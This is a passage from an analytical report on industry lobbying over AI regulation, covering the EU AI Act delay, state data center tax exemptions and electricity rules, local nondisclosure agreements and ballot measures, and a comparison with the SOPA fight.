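The delay gives companies more than extra time, because the act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring system first sold in 2027 would have had to comply under the old date, but under the new one its developer may be able to keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements.

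Besides the concessions to companies, the amendments add new prohibited uses of AI and give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Industry demands and missing standards

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out a pause. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

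Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the budgets declared in the EU's lobbying register in 2025 and found that the digital industry spent €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. The groups also counted well over 100 meetings between large technology companies and senior Commission officials in the first half of 2025. Like the American totals, these budgets aren't divided by issue, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much went into delaying the AI Act.

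The Commission justified the delay by saying that companies needed technical standards, which turn a general duty such as "accuracy" into something an engineer can test. It had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to allow standards and guidelines to be in place first. Danish Standards helps to write such standards, so it isn't a neutral source, but nobody seriously disputes that the standards were late. Company employees also sit on the committees that write them, so the industry had some control over the timing.

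The companies' letter also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The Commission refused. It published a code of practice for those models in July 2025, and the rules began on schedule in August. It did propose a delay for the high-risk rules, for which guidance wasn't ready, as we would expect if missing standards were the reason for the delay. But the general-purpose rules fall mostly on American developers, while the high-risk rules also affect many European manufacturers, so the Commission may have been more willing to help European companies.

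The need to wait for standards explains the final dates less well. The November proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, as Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. The adopted law uses fixed dates, so companies keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, which is a reasonable argument for them, but a separate one from waiting for standards.

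On the available evidence, the EU probably postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late. Lobbying may have affected how long the postponement lasted and which companies benefited.

### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful Colorado records would be the drafts that circulated on August 24 and 25, 2025, with the names of the people who marked them up. They would show whether companies rejected the deal before or after Rodriguez removed the liability exceptions. Notes and successive drafts from the governor's group, which met partly in private, could show who first proposed dropping the risk assessments and what consumer groups got in return. The calculations behind the state's cost estimates would also help. If agencies produced them before officials asked for a delay in May 2025, cost is a more credible motive than if the governor's office requested them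 afterward.

For the EU, researchers could compare the standards bodies' delivery forecasts from 2025 with the Commission's early drafts of the omnibus. If the Commission derived the 16 months from those forecasts, the practical explanation would be much stronger. If its officials chose a length close to the two years in the companies' letter and looked for a justification later, lobbying would be the better explanation. Notes of the Commission's meetings with companies could show which happened, and the negotiating papers of the Parliament and Council could show who asked for fixed dates.

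## State tax breaks and electricity rules for data centers

Data center companies lobby state legislatures largely to keep laws that already favor them. Most states offer these companies tax incentives, usually a sales tax exemption that remains in force until it expires or the legislature repeals it. To block a repeal, a trade association only has to stop the bill in one chamber or persuade the governor to veto it.

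The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 38 states with data center incentives in April 2026. Lawmakers had considered repeal in at least nine states that year and introduced bills to scale back or modify the incentives in 28, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Two months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) had found bills to end or tighten incentives in 14 states. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of these bills never get a hearing, but interest in cutting the incentives was widespread.

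### What an exemption is worth

Virginia's sales tax is at least 5.3 percent, according to Diaz and Levy's *Virginia has a data center boon* (2026). A company that buys $1 billion of servers there would owe $53 million in tax without the exemption and owes nothing with it. Servers go out of date within several years, and replacing all of them once at the same price would bring the company's total savings to $106 million.

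State legislatures decide who qualifies for an exemption but usually don't cap the total, so the cost rises with construction. Georgia's exemption cost the state $10 million in 2020, and a state audit projected $625 million for the fiscal year beginning in July 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk* (Andrews 2026) reports that Virginia's finance staff expect the state's exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and up to $1.79 billion by fiscal 2032. Diaz and Levy give $1.6 billion a year. One percentage point of Virginia's 5.3 percent sales tax goes to local governments, and excluding it would reduce $1.6 billion to $1.3 billion, which may explain the difference.

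These figures show the tax that companies didn't pay. A state that ended its exemption would collect less than that, because some companies would build elsewhere. The main factual dispute is how many would do so. The Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Business Community Letter to Conferees and Leadership* (2026) cites state agencies' findings that 90 to 100 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption. But in the Georgia audit, the University of Georgia found that about 70 percent of the state's data center construction would have happened anyway.

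Suppose companies plan $1 billion of purchases in Virginia and the state ends its exemption. If 90 percent of the purchases go elsewhere, the state collects $5.3 million in sales tax and loses any other taxes the missing $900 million of investment would have produced. If 30 percent go elsewhere, it collects $37 million. Both official estimates could be right for their own states. Both would probably change if neighboring states also ended their exemptions, because companies would have fewer places to go for lower costs.

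### The industry's allies in statehouses

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, leads the defense of the exemptions. The Virginia Public Access Project, which publishes the state's lobbying and campaign finance records, lists five lobbyists who registered for the coalition between May and December 2025: its president, its director of Virginia government affairs and three lobbyists from the firms Hunton Andrews Kurth and Troutman Pepper Locke. The registrations describe the lobbyists' work in phrases such as "Legislation related to the data center industry", so they don't show who worked on which bill.

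The coalition tells legislators that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and that changing the rules would drive investment away. Its members can make that warning credible because they choose where to build.

Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, benefits from data centers' growing demand for electricity and is the state's top political donor. It gave more than $13 million to both parties from 2024 through August 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Could Show How to Manage Data Center Growth*. Virginia doesn't limit political contributions. Luke Torian, who chairs the House of Delegates' budget committee and defended the data-center tax exemption in 2026, has received $1.04 million from Dominion, according to Augusta Free Press' *Clean Virginia putting pressure on Spanberger, House Dems*. Dominion has many interests in the legislature, so the donations can't be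 tied to this issue.

Donations do not always decide a politician's position. Clean Virginia, an advocacy group that wants to end the state's tax exemption for data centers, gave $1.2 million to Governor Abigail Spanberger's 2025 campaign. Spanberger then opposed ending the exemption.

Construction unions give the industry access to Democrats who might otherwise be hostile. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers lobbied to keep Virginia's exemption, and a building trades leader in Georgia told Bloomberg Government that ending the state's exemption early would break a promise to workers. A Virginia state study found that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs in 2023, most of them in construction. Virginia's largest teachers' union, however, backed repeal because the revenue could go to schools, according to NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*.

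Local governments often support data centers because they collect property tax on them, while the state loses most of the sales tax. Delegate Shelly Simonds, a Virginia Democrat, told Inside Climate News that the state had "inadvertently created a monstrous money-making machine for local governments". Virginia's Loudoun County took in $733 million from data centers in fiscal 2023, almost a third of its tax revenue. In Georgia, the developer of a proposed $17 billion campus called Project Sail says it would pay Coweta County $100 million a year.

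### Virginia's 2025 session

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislators introduced at least 33 bills about them in 2025, by Inside Climate News' count. Twenty-two never got out of committee. Five passed, and four became law after Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed one. Other totals differ depending on what counts as a data center bill. Cardinal News counted about 20, and DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025) counted more than 40, but both also found that very few passed.

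All seven bills that would have changed the tax incentives died in committee. Some would have made companies meet energy-efficiency or minimum-wage standards to qualify.

A dozen lawmakers who spoke to Inside Climate News blamed strong lobbying by technology companies and a reluctance to interfere with local officials' decisions. The Data Center Coalition testified against many of the 33 bills. After the session, McGuireWoods Consulting, which represented several data center developers, claimed in *Virginia Legislative Session Concludes on Positive Note for Data Center Industry* (2025) that the industry and its advocates had "ensured changes to the regulatory climate that served Virginia well". A lobbying firm has reason to tell prospective clients this, and the statement doesn't name a bill that the firm stopped or changed.

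Timing also contributed to the delay. The legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), published a long-awaited report on data centers on December 9, 2024, less than a month before the session. Delegate Josh Thomas, who sponsored the bill that Youngkin vetoed, told Cardinal News that this left too little time to write the best legislation. The short time may explain some weak drafts, but it doesn't explain why the committees refused to hear most of the bills.

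### Who pays for new power plants and lines

A utility recovers the cost of a new power plant or transmission line from its customers. State regulators sort customers into classes, such as households and large businesses, and decide how much each class pays. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment that it needs only because of new data centers. If regulators split the cost in proportion to electricity demand and data centers account for 40 percent of demand, other customers pay $600 million.

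JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were paying their appropriate share of electricity costs at the time. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's costs by 2040.

Two Virginia bills in 2025 addressed how electricity costs are divided between data centers and other customers. SB 960, by Senators Russet Perry, a Democrat, and Richard Stuart, a Republican, would have required the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, to determine that year whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing data centers. If they were, the commission would have had to write rules to "eliminate or minimize" the subsidy. Delegate Irene Shin's HB 2084 would have required Dominion and Appalachian Power to put data centers in a separate customer class.

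After several rounds of amendments, the two bills had identical text that no longer included the words "data center". Both bills directed the commission to determine whether existing customer classes were reasonable and to "consider creating" new ones, which the commission could already do. Perry let SB 960 die rather than put her name to the new wording. Shin's bill became law, and Shin defended it as a clear signal of what legislators wanted.

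The amendments suited companies that didn't want a separate class, but Cardinal News and Inside Climate News don't identify who asked for them. Perry called the final wording "the only palatable language for passage", which shows that a stronger bill lacked the votes. But Senator Bill Stanley, a Republican, voted against both bills because he thought a "reasonable" classification was too vague and wanted utilities or developers to pay for new lines and substations.

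The regulator then did much of what the legislature had declined to require. In November 2025 it created a separate class for Dominion customers that need 25 megawatts or more. From 2027 these customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if they use less. Dominion had itself proposed a separate class, as protection in case the expected demand never arrived.

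A regulator can still impose a rule that companies lobbied out of a law. Shin's law may have encouraged the commission, but it already had the power to act and a proposal from Dominion, so it could easily have reached the same decision without the law.

In 2026 the legislature went further by passing SB 253, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center bills dominated this year’s General Assembly. Here’s what passed* (2026). The bill lets the commission assign data centers more of the cost of power that Dominion buys at regional auctions, as well as the cost of substations and distribution lines that mainly serve them, but does not require it to.

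### Virginia's 2026 budget dispute

In February 2026 the Virginia Senate passed a budget that would have ended the sales tax exemption, which otherwise runs until 2035. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, led the effort, and 21 Democrats and seven Republicans voted for the budget. House Democrats and Spanberger, also a Democrat, argued that repeal would break a commitment to companies that had already invested. The legislature adjourned in March without a budget, and by June the state was close to its first government shutdown.

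The proposals changed as follows, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, and Andrews.

| Proposal | Sales tax exemption | New charge on data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate, February | Ends early | None, but companies pay sales tax |
| House, early 2026 | Stays, with energy and environmental conditions | None |
| House, June | Stays while a commission studies it | None |
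| Senate, June | Stays | Fee of about $1.7 billion over two years |
| Final budget, June | Stays | Electricity tax of up to $1.2 billion over two years |

The final tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs from July 1, 2026, to July 1, 2028. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe about $9.6 million annually. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to data centers in proportion to what they paid. Tax collections reach that limit when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. If they used 20 percent more, refunds would lower the tax to about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

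In *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, Greenberg Traurig infers from the tax's cap and expiration date that the legislature wanted to balance the budget, not discourage construction. The inference is reasonable, because a tax meant to limit electricity use would keep rising even at very high levels of use.

Both sides could claim a partial win. The exemption will cost the state an estimated $2.65 billion over the two years, and the new tax recovers at most 45 percent of that, so the industry pays up to $1.2 billion more than under the previous law. The Data Center Coalition still said the deal showed that "Virginia is no longer a reliable partner", and a climate group called it a half-measure.

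In a public letter on March 9, more than 50 businesses and associations asked budget negotiators to keep the exemption, according to the Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Virginia Businesses and Business Leaders Urge General Assembly to Protect State’s Economy* (2026). House leaders had already chosen to keep it. The coalition's Virginia arm spent at least $708,000 on television ads starting June 9, ten days before the deal, although about $243,000 of that was for ads to run in October and November. Neither the letter nor the ads can explain why the House and the governor first took the industry's side. Private meetings might explain it, but so might Spanberger's fear of what she called "totally foreseeable legal action".

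The evidence of influence is better for the conditions the House wanted to attach. Companies would have had to install cleaner backup generators by July 2031 and meet clean-energy targets ten years earlier than Dominion must. According to DLA Piper (2026), the coalition called the conditions unattainable and warned that they would disqualify many existing data centers. That objection was public by March 9, and the House dropped the conditions in June. House leaders may also have wanted a simpler offer with the shutdown deadline approaching. The coalition's president complained about "onerous new regulations" in the final budget, so the coalition didn't get everything it wanted on regulation either.

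### Georgia's attempts to end its exemption

Georgia created its data center tax exemption in 2018 after Switch, a data center developer, lobbied so hard for it that the legislation became known as the "Switch bill". Switch built a large campus near Atlanta soon afterward. The lobbying for this bill is stronger evidence of a company's influence than anything in the later fights over repeal, because Switch's request came before the bill and legislators associated the bill with the company. It doesn't show whether Switch would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

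In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to pause the state's tax exemption for data centers for two years. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, vetoed the bill, writing that it would undermine investments that data center operators and their customers had already made. The state lost far more revenue to the exemption over the next two years.

State Senator Matt Brass, a Republican who had voted for the 2018 law, led another attempt in 2026 with SB 410, which would have ended the exemption for new projects. Brass lives near the site of Project Sail and told Bloomberg Government that local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue". The Senate passed the bill in March, but senators wanted to use the money to cut income taxes, while House members wanted to use it to pay for a cap on property taxes. Brass also had to negotiate with Kemp's office to avoid a second veto.

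Georgia's session ended with the exemption intact. Legislators cut the income tax anyway and eliminated several smaller tax breaks, including one for electric vehicle chargers (Tagami, 2026, *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*). The Data Center Coalition and construction unions had argued for keeping the exemption and may have influenced House members, but the dispute over the revenue and the threat of a veto could have stopped repeal without them.

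Kemp continued to defend the industry after polls showed opposition to data centers. *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (Bluestein, 2026) reports an April poll in which nearly 53 percent of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75 percent of likely Democratic ones disapproved of a data center in their community. Kemp said the United States was in a race with China that it had to win. He leaves office in January 2027, so he had less to fear from voters than most politicians. His successor, Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned on a construction moratorium and said after winning that "All things related to data centers will be on the table".

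Ending the data center exemption might not save Georgia much money unless legislators also change a second tax break. Technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment can claim a separate exemption, which expires in 2028. A state analysis published in November 2026 estimated that if legislators extended the equipment exemption but let the data center exemption expire in 2031, data centers would switch to the equipment exemption. The revenue lost through that exemption would then rise from about $178 million in 2031 to more than $1.1 billion in 2032. The industry could therefore lose a highly visible vote on data centers and still recover most of the benefit through a routine extension that few residents would notice.

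### States that cut their incentives

Washington State passed a narrower cut to its tax break. A law signed in April 2026 ended the tax exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers starting in July, according to Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026). New data centers keep their exemption. Diaz and Levy report that the change would raise $83 million for the state in its first year.

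The cut was easier to defend partly because it targeted existing data centers. A company choosing a site for a new building can compare tax rates in a dozen states, but one that already has a building, a power connection and staff in Washington can't move them cheaply. It could still expand elsewhere, so its threat to leave is weaker but still has some force.

Minnesota ended its tax exemption on electricity for the largest data centers in 2025 and imposed a fee on their power use. In May 2026, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine announced that the state would stop considering new applications for its exemption while it studied data centers' effects, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she would seek to repeal exemptions for large data centers. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in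 2024 and expanded it in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (2026).

### Why the exemptions last

Fear of losing projects best explains why the exemptions survived before 2026. Legislators and governors gave it as their reason, including some with no obvious need for the industry's money, and it fits the way states copied one another's incentives. The fear is reasonable because states compete for projects, and Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, considers tax incentives a key factor in where large companies build.

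Lobbyists reinforce this fear by repeating the warning to legislators whenever a bill comes up. The coalition can also help stop a bill in committee, before most members have to take a position. But a governor who already believes that repeal would drive companies away doesn't need much persuading, so the number of lobbyists is a poor measure of their effect.

The fear may also be exaggerated. The developer of Project Sail said it chose Coweta County mainly because the site was close to existing power infrastructure. If electricity is harder to find than a tax break, companies will accept a higher tax bill to get it. Senator Stuart of Virginia likewise predicted that repeal "ain't going to slow this train down one iota". Virginia's new tax will provide some evidence, although a company that had already started building in 2026 would probably finish regardless.

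In 2026 the industry's threat to leave carried less weight because so many states were reconsidering their incentives at once. Aton attributes the Virginia Senate's confidence partly to this. Voters had also turned against data centers, and the exemptions had become so expensive that ending them could pay for tax cuts or teachers' raises. The industry was lobbying at least as much as before, and it bought prime-time advertising in Virginia to defend a tax break that had drawn little attention for years. This suggests that public opinion changed the outcome more than any change in lobbying did.

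Existing law still favors the companies because Virginia's electricity tax expires in July 2028, while its sales tax exemption lasts until 2035. If the legislature does nothing more, data centers will keep the exemption for seven years after the tax ends.

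## Local approval of data centers

A state tax exemption makes a data center cheaper to build, but the company still needs permission to build on a particular site. In most of the United States, a county board, city council or township board grants that permission. These bodies decide whether to rezone farmland for industry and whether to issue permits, and they often set the terms on which the local water system will serve the site. They can also cut a company's property tax, or use a district's future property tax revenue to pay for its roads and pipes.

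Local officials can also adopt a construction moratorium, usually to gain time to write zoning rules for data centers. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the November 2026 election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* covers 42 local ordinances and ballot measures on data centers, 33 of which passed in 2026, although its list isn't exhaustive.

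### Why local pressure differs from lobbying in a capital

A developer may need only a few votes. In most Ohio counties, two of the three commissioners can approve an agreement. Many local officials have other jobs, and few have staff who have reviewed a project that uses as much electricity as a city. They often depend on the developer's engineers and lawyers for studies and draft agreements. This resembles the legislative subsidy that lobbyists give to members of Congress, except that the developer is also negotiating against the government it is helping.

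One project can also transform a small government's budget. Meta plans a $1 billion data center in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, and pledged $8 million for the city's emergency services, or about $400 per resident (WHIO, *Meta revealed as company behind proposed Piqua data center*, 2026). Offering the same amount per resident to the whole state would cost nearly $5 billion.

Disclosure is weaker too, because many small towns don't require lobbyists to register. A developer can meet each council member privately and leave little public record beyond emails and calendar entries.

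### A project under a nondisclosure agreement

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) between a developer and a local government stops the government from telling the public about a proposed deal. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*.

A developer usually approaches the local government's economic development staff first, often through a shell company and under a code name. It asks them to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it tells them who will use the site or how much water and power the project needs. Elected officials may sign as well. The agreement limits what they can say about the project but doesn't oblige them to vote for it.

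Amazon Web Services and the developer Beale Infrastructure spent nearly two years negotiating a $3.6 billion, 290-acre campus near Tucson, Arizona, under nondisclosure agreements, according to Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen. During that time, residents couldn't find out how much water the project was expected to use. In June 2025, the Pima County board held the first major vote on the project and agreed, 3 to 2, to sell and rezone the land. In July, local reporters learned from county documents that Amazon was involved. In August, the Tucson city council, which would have had to annex the site and supply the water, unanimously rejected the project.

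The two votes fit the view that secrecy helps developers, but they don't prove it. The county was selling land, while the city was deciding whether to supply water in a desert, so the council might have refused even if residents had known everything from the start.

Secrecy probably affects a vote mainly by giving opponents less time. Residents get a few weeks to examine a proposal that the developer has worked on for years, and officials who have signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to answer their questions. By the time the proposal is public, staff have also negotiated most of the terms, so a council that wants a large change must reopen the whole deal.

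Residents sometimes don't learn which company is behind a data center until after local officials vote on it. Piqua's commissioners approved one in November 2025, nine months before Meta's role became public.

### The case for confidentiality and faster approval

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. If landowners learn that Amazon is the buyer, they will ask for more money, and the owner of the last parcel can hold up the whole purchase. Rivals could also learn where a company plans to expand. Companies compare many sites and abandon most of them, so announcing each one would alarm residents about projects that will never be built. Sometimes the developer has no tenant to name. Smartland Energy, which proposed a gas plant and an adjoining data center site in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said the data center's eventual user was still undecided.

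These reasons mostly apply before a company has secured its land, and they don't justify withholding a project's expected water use from residents until after officials vote. An NDA that expired when the developer applied for rezoning would protect the land purchase and still give the public time to respond. Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs with local governments, which suggests large developers can manage without them.

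The argument for speed is stronger. If a company has $1 billion tied up in a project and could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere, each month of delay costs it almost $7 million. Neighbors also bear most of a data center's burdens, while its users live all over the world, so a council that considers only its own residents may reject a worthwhile project. But these are reasons for firm deadlines and compensation for neighbors, neither of which requires secrecy.

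### Bills to ban the agreements

Noël reports that lawmakers in at least ten states have introduced bills to restrict or ban NDAs in data center deals. Most of the bills with a known result failed.

In Minnesota, two Republicans and two Democrats wrote a bill to ban local governments' use of nondisclosure agreements. Its House sponsor, Emma Greenman, met with associations representing the state's cities and counties. An amendment then limited the ban to projects that use local public money or borrowing, and the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* attributes the amendment to that meeting. This is fairly good evidence of influence by local governments, rather than by technology companies.

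FOX 9's *Bill to stop MN cities and counties from signing non-disclosure agreements* reports that the narrower bill stalled in a House committee in April 2026, when every Republican on the committee voted against it. One opponent, Representative Scott, argued that residents could already request the non-disclosure agreements under the state's public records law. KAXE's *After setback in the House, ban on NDAs has narrow path forward* (2026) points out that residents in every municipality would have to keep sending requests to find them all.

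North Dakota's bill had a stronger penalty. A company that signed an NDA with an agency would have been unable to get a permit or zoning change from that agency, and could have lost a permit if the NDA came to light later. According to States Newsroom, Governor Kelly Armstrong favored the ban but told lawmakers that existing records law already prevented officials from signing NDAs. The Senate rejected the bill on September 3 (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*).

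A Wisconsin bill to ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data center projects exempted agreements that only protect trade secrets, which answered one of the industry's better objections. Four of the state's seven major data center projects had involved NDAs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). The bill had eight Republican sponsors but expired in March without passing, BillTrack50 shows. Wyoming lawmakers quickly rejected a broader ban, and a Pennsylvania bill went to committee, according to Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements*.

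### How residents force a second decision

In many places, residents can petition for a referendum on an ordinance their council has passed. In Mason, Michigan, opponents collected 700 signatures against an ordinance containing data-center regulations they considered inadequate. The council voted 4–2 to repeal the ordinance in March 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

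The petition clearly caused this reversal, but it may not have changed the council's mind. Mayor Russell Whipple said that waiting for a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months. By repealing it instead, the council could pass a new ordinance, or even the same one, at its next meeting.

Procedural rules often decide whether residents get a vote. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. But *Ohio Supreme Court sides with Ashville residents* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that the court ruled a village official couldn't refuse to certify the residents' petition.

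Opponents of data centers had won two important votes by the summer of 2026. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for tax districts over $10 million. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86 percent to 14 percent, blocking at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

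### The November 2026 ballot measures

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures on the ballot in 10 states on November 3. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. Another count, in The Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), found 47 measures, of which 44 had gone against data centers, one had gone in their favor and two were undecided.

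| Place | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | Passed, about 2 to 1 |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban data centers | Passed, nearly 77% |
| Perry, Ohio | Make data centers with tax incentives guarantee promised local revenue with a bond | Passed, over 87% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four parcels for data centers | Rejected, about 80% |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centers in a designated area | Rejected |
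| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for a project over $450 million at one site | Passed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Add a review for industrial projects, including data centers | Rejected |

The industry won only in Harwood, which has 940 residents. Opponents of data centers won all the other votes. They needed a "yes" in some and a "no" in others, so a general habit of voting against ballot measures can't explain the results.

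The 41 measures amounted to fewer than 41 separate tests of opinion. Ohio had 21 measures in only 18 communities because Wilmington voted separately on each of its four parcels. Nine Ohio communities passed measures based on a proposal by Conserve Ohio, a group that opposes large data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some measures were only advisory, including several in Illinois.

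More than half of the ballot measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Residents start petitions where opposition is already strong, so the results probably overstate how badly data centers would do in an average town. But opposition was common elsewhere too, with 76 percent of voters in one exit poll saying they would oppose a new data center in their community (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

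Campaign spending is poorly documented. Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, spent at least $2.54 million on television, according to an analysis cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Ruddock writes that the group "went big in Ohio", but some of those ads may have targeted the state's Senate race, in which data centers were also an issue. Local committees in Ohio report their spending to county boards of elections, and the national tallies of results don't include it, so the $2.54 million can't be compared with what opponents spent.

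### Influence over voters and over officials

The results are good evidence that the industry couldn't win over voters once a local dispute reached the ballot. The four-point national swing toward Democrats is far too small to explain majorities of 70 percent or more in several Ohio towns.

People near a proposed data center expect it to harm each of them substantially, so they have as much reason to organize as the developer does, unlike the scattered citizens in Stigler's account of regulatory capture. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the Upper Sandusky petition, said that residents were already concerned and that her group just had to reach them in time. The opponents' campaign therefore probably did more to get the question on the ballot than to change anyone's mind.

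The votes are weaker evidence about developers' influence over officials. Piqua's commissioners approved the data center that voters later rejected. Voters also recalled three of the commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor. The developer may have persuaded the commissioners to approve the project, or they may simply have wanted the tax revenue.

Recalls could deter other officials, much as super PACs hope to deter legislators. By December, some residents of Union, Ohio, wanted to recall their city leaders over a planned data center, according to WHIO's *Some citizens want city leaders recalled over plans to build data center* (2026). The leaders still said they saw no downsides to the project. An earlier attempt to recall Port Washington's mayor had failed.

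Officials elsewhere in Ohio also kept approving projects. On November 18, Pike County commissioners approved a nonbinding term sheet with the developer SB Energy for an AI data center campus. The parties had finalized it at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*).

The industry changed its public message. The day after the election, the trade group Infrastructure for America released a "good actor pledge" in which its members promised to operate transparently and avoid straining local power and water supplies. The pledge is voluntary, so its value will depend on whether members disclose projects earlier.

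### Moving the decision to state or federal officials

A developer that expects local officials to reject a data center can look for a site where they have less power. The Trump administration has sped up federal permits for data centers and, in a July 2025 executive order, told agencies to make federal land available for them. Local zoning has much less force on federal land, though it still applies to private land even when federal permits are issued faster. Working with a state institution can also reduce local control. Michigan's public universities, for example, are largely exempt from local zoning, and residents of Ypsilanti Township are fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

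Opponents sometimes turn to state governments as well. Maine's legislature passed a statewide construction moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. In September, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. He then lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium.

Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and hopes to hold a vote in 2027. The number of signatures it needs depends on turnout in the last election for governor, so record turnout in November has made the petition harder (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*). The amendment would ban large data centers even in towns that want them, so it would take the decision away from local officials, as would a state law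 forcing them to accept one.

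## Comparison with earlier fights over technology regulation

In the 2010s, ride-hailing companies asked state legislatures to override city rules they disliked, much as AI companies have asked Congress to override state rules. That campaign and four others are useful comparisons because they differed in how united the industry was, how much the public noticed and who made the decision. They can help show which parts of the AI and data center disputes are new, but not how often lobbying works, because people remember these fights partly for a dramatic win or loss.

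### The SOPA and PIPA copyright bills

In 2011, the film and music industries wanted Congress to pass the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have made it easier to block foreign websites that offered pirated material and to cut off payments to them. The bills had sponsors in both parties and the support of the US Chamber of Commerce. An earlier version had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in 2010.

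Internet companies argued that the bills threatened free speech and would burden them with damaging regulation. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia's English-language site went dark in protest, as did, by the organizers' count, at least 75,000 other sites. Google collected 7 million signatures on a petition. Sponsors abandoned the bills, and leaders in both chambers shelved them two days after the protest (Fram 2012, *Online companies win piracy fight*).

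Fram's description of the internet companies as outspent is true of campaign money but not of lobbying, where the two industries' budgets were almost equal. Over six years, sitting senators had received $14.4 million from entertainment groups that supported the bills and $2 million from internet groups that opposed them. Across all issues, entertainment companies spent $91.7 million on lobbying in 2011 and computer and internet companies spent $93 million, according to *Protest exposes Silicon Valley Hollywood rivalry* (2012).

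Conventional lobbying also contributed to the result, as Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) argues. BusinessTech's *Silicon Valley blindsides Hollywood on piracy* (2012), a republished Reuters article, reports that movie executives met Vice President Joe Biden and the White House chief of staff in early December. Google's chairman and several technology investors met the same two officials a week later. White House officials publicly voiced concerns about the bills in mid-January, before the blackout, so the blackout can't explain their statement. However, they were responding to online petitions as well as to what executives had told them.

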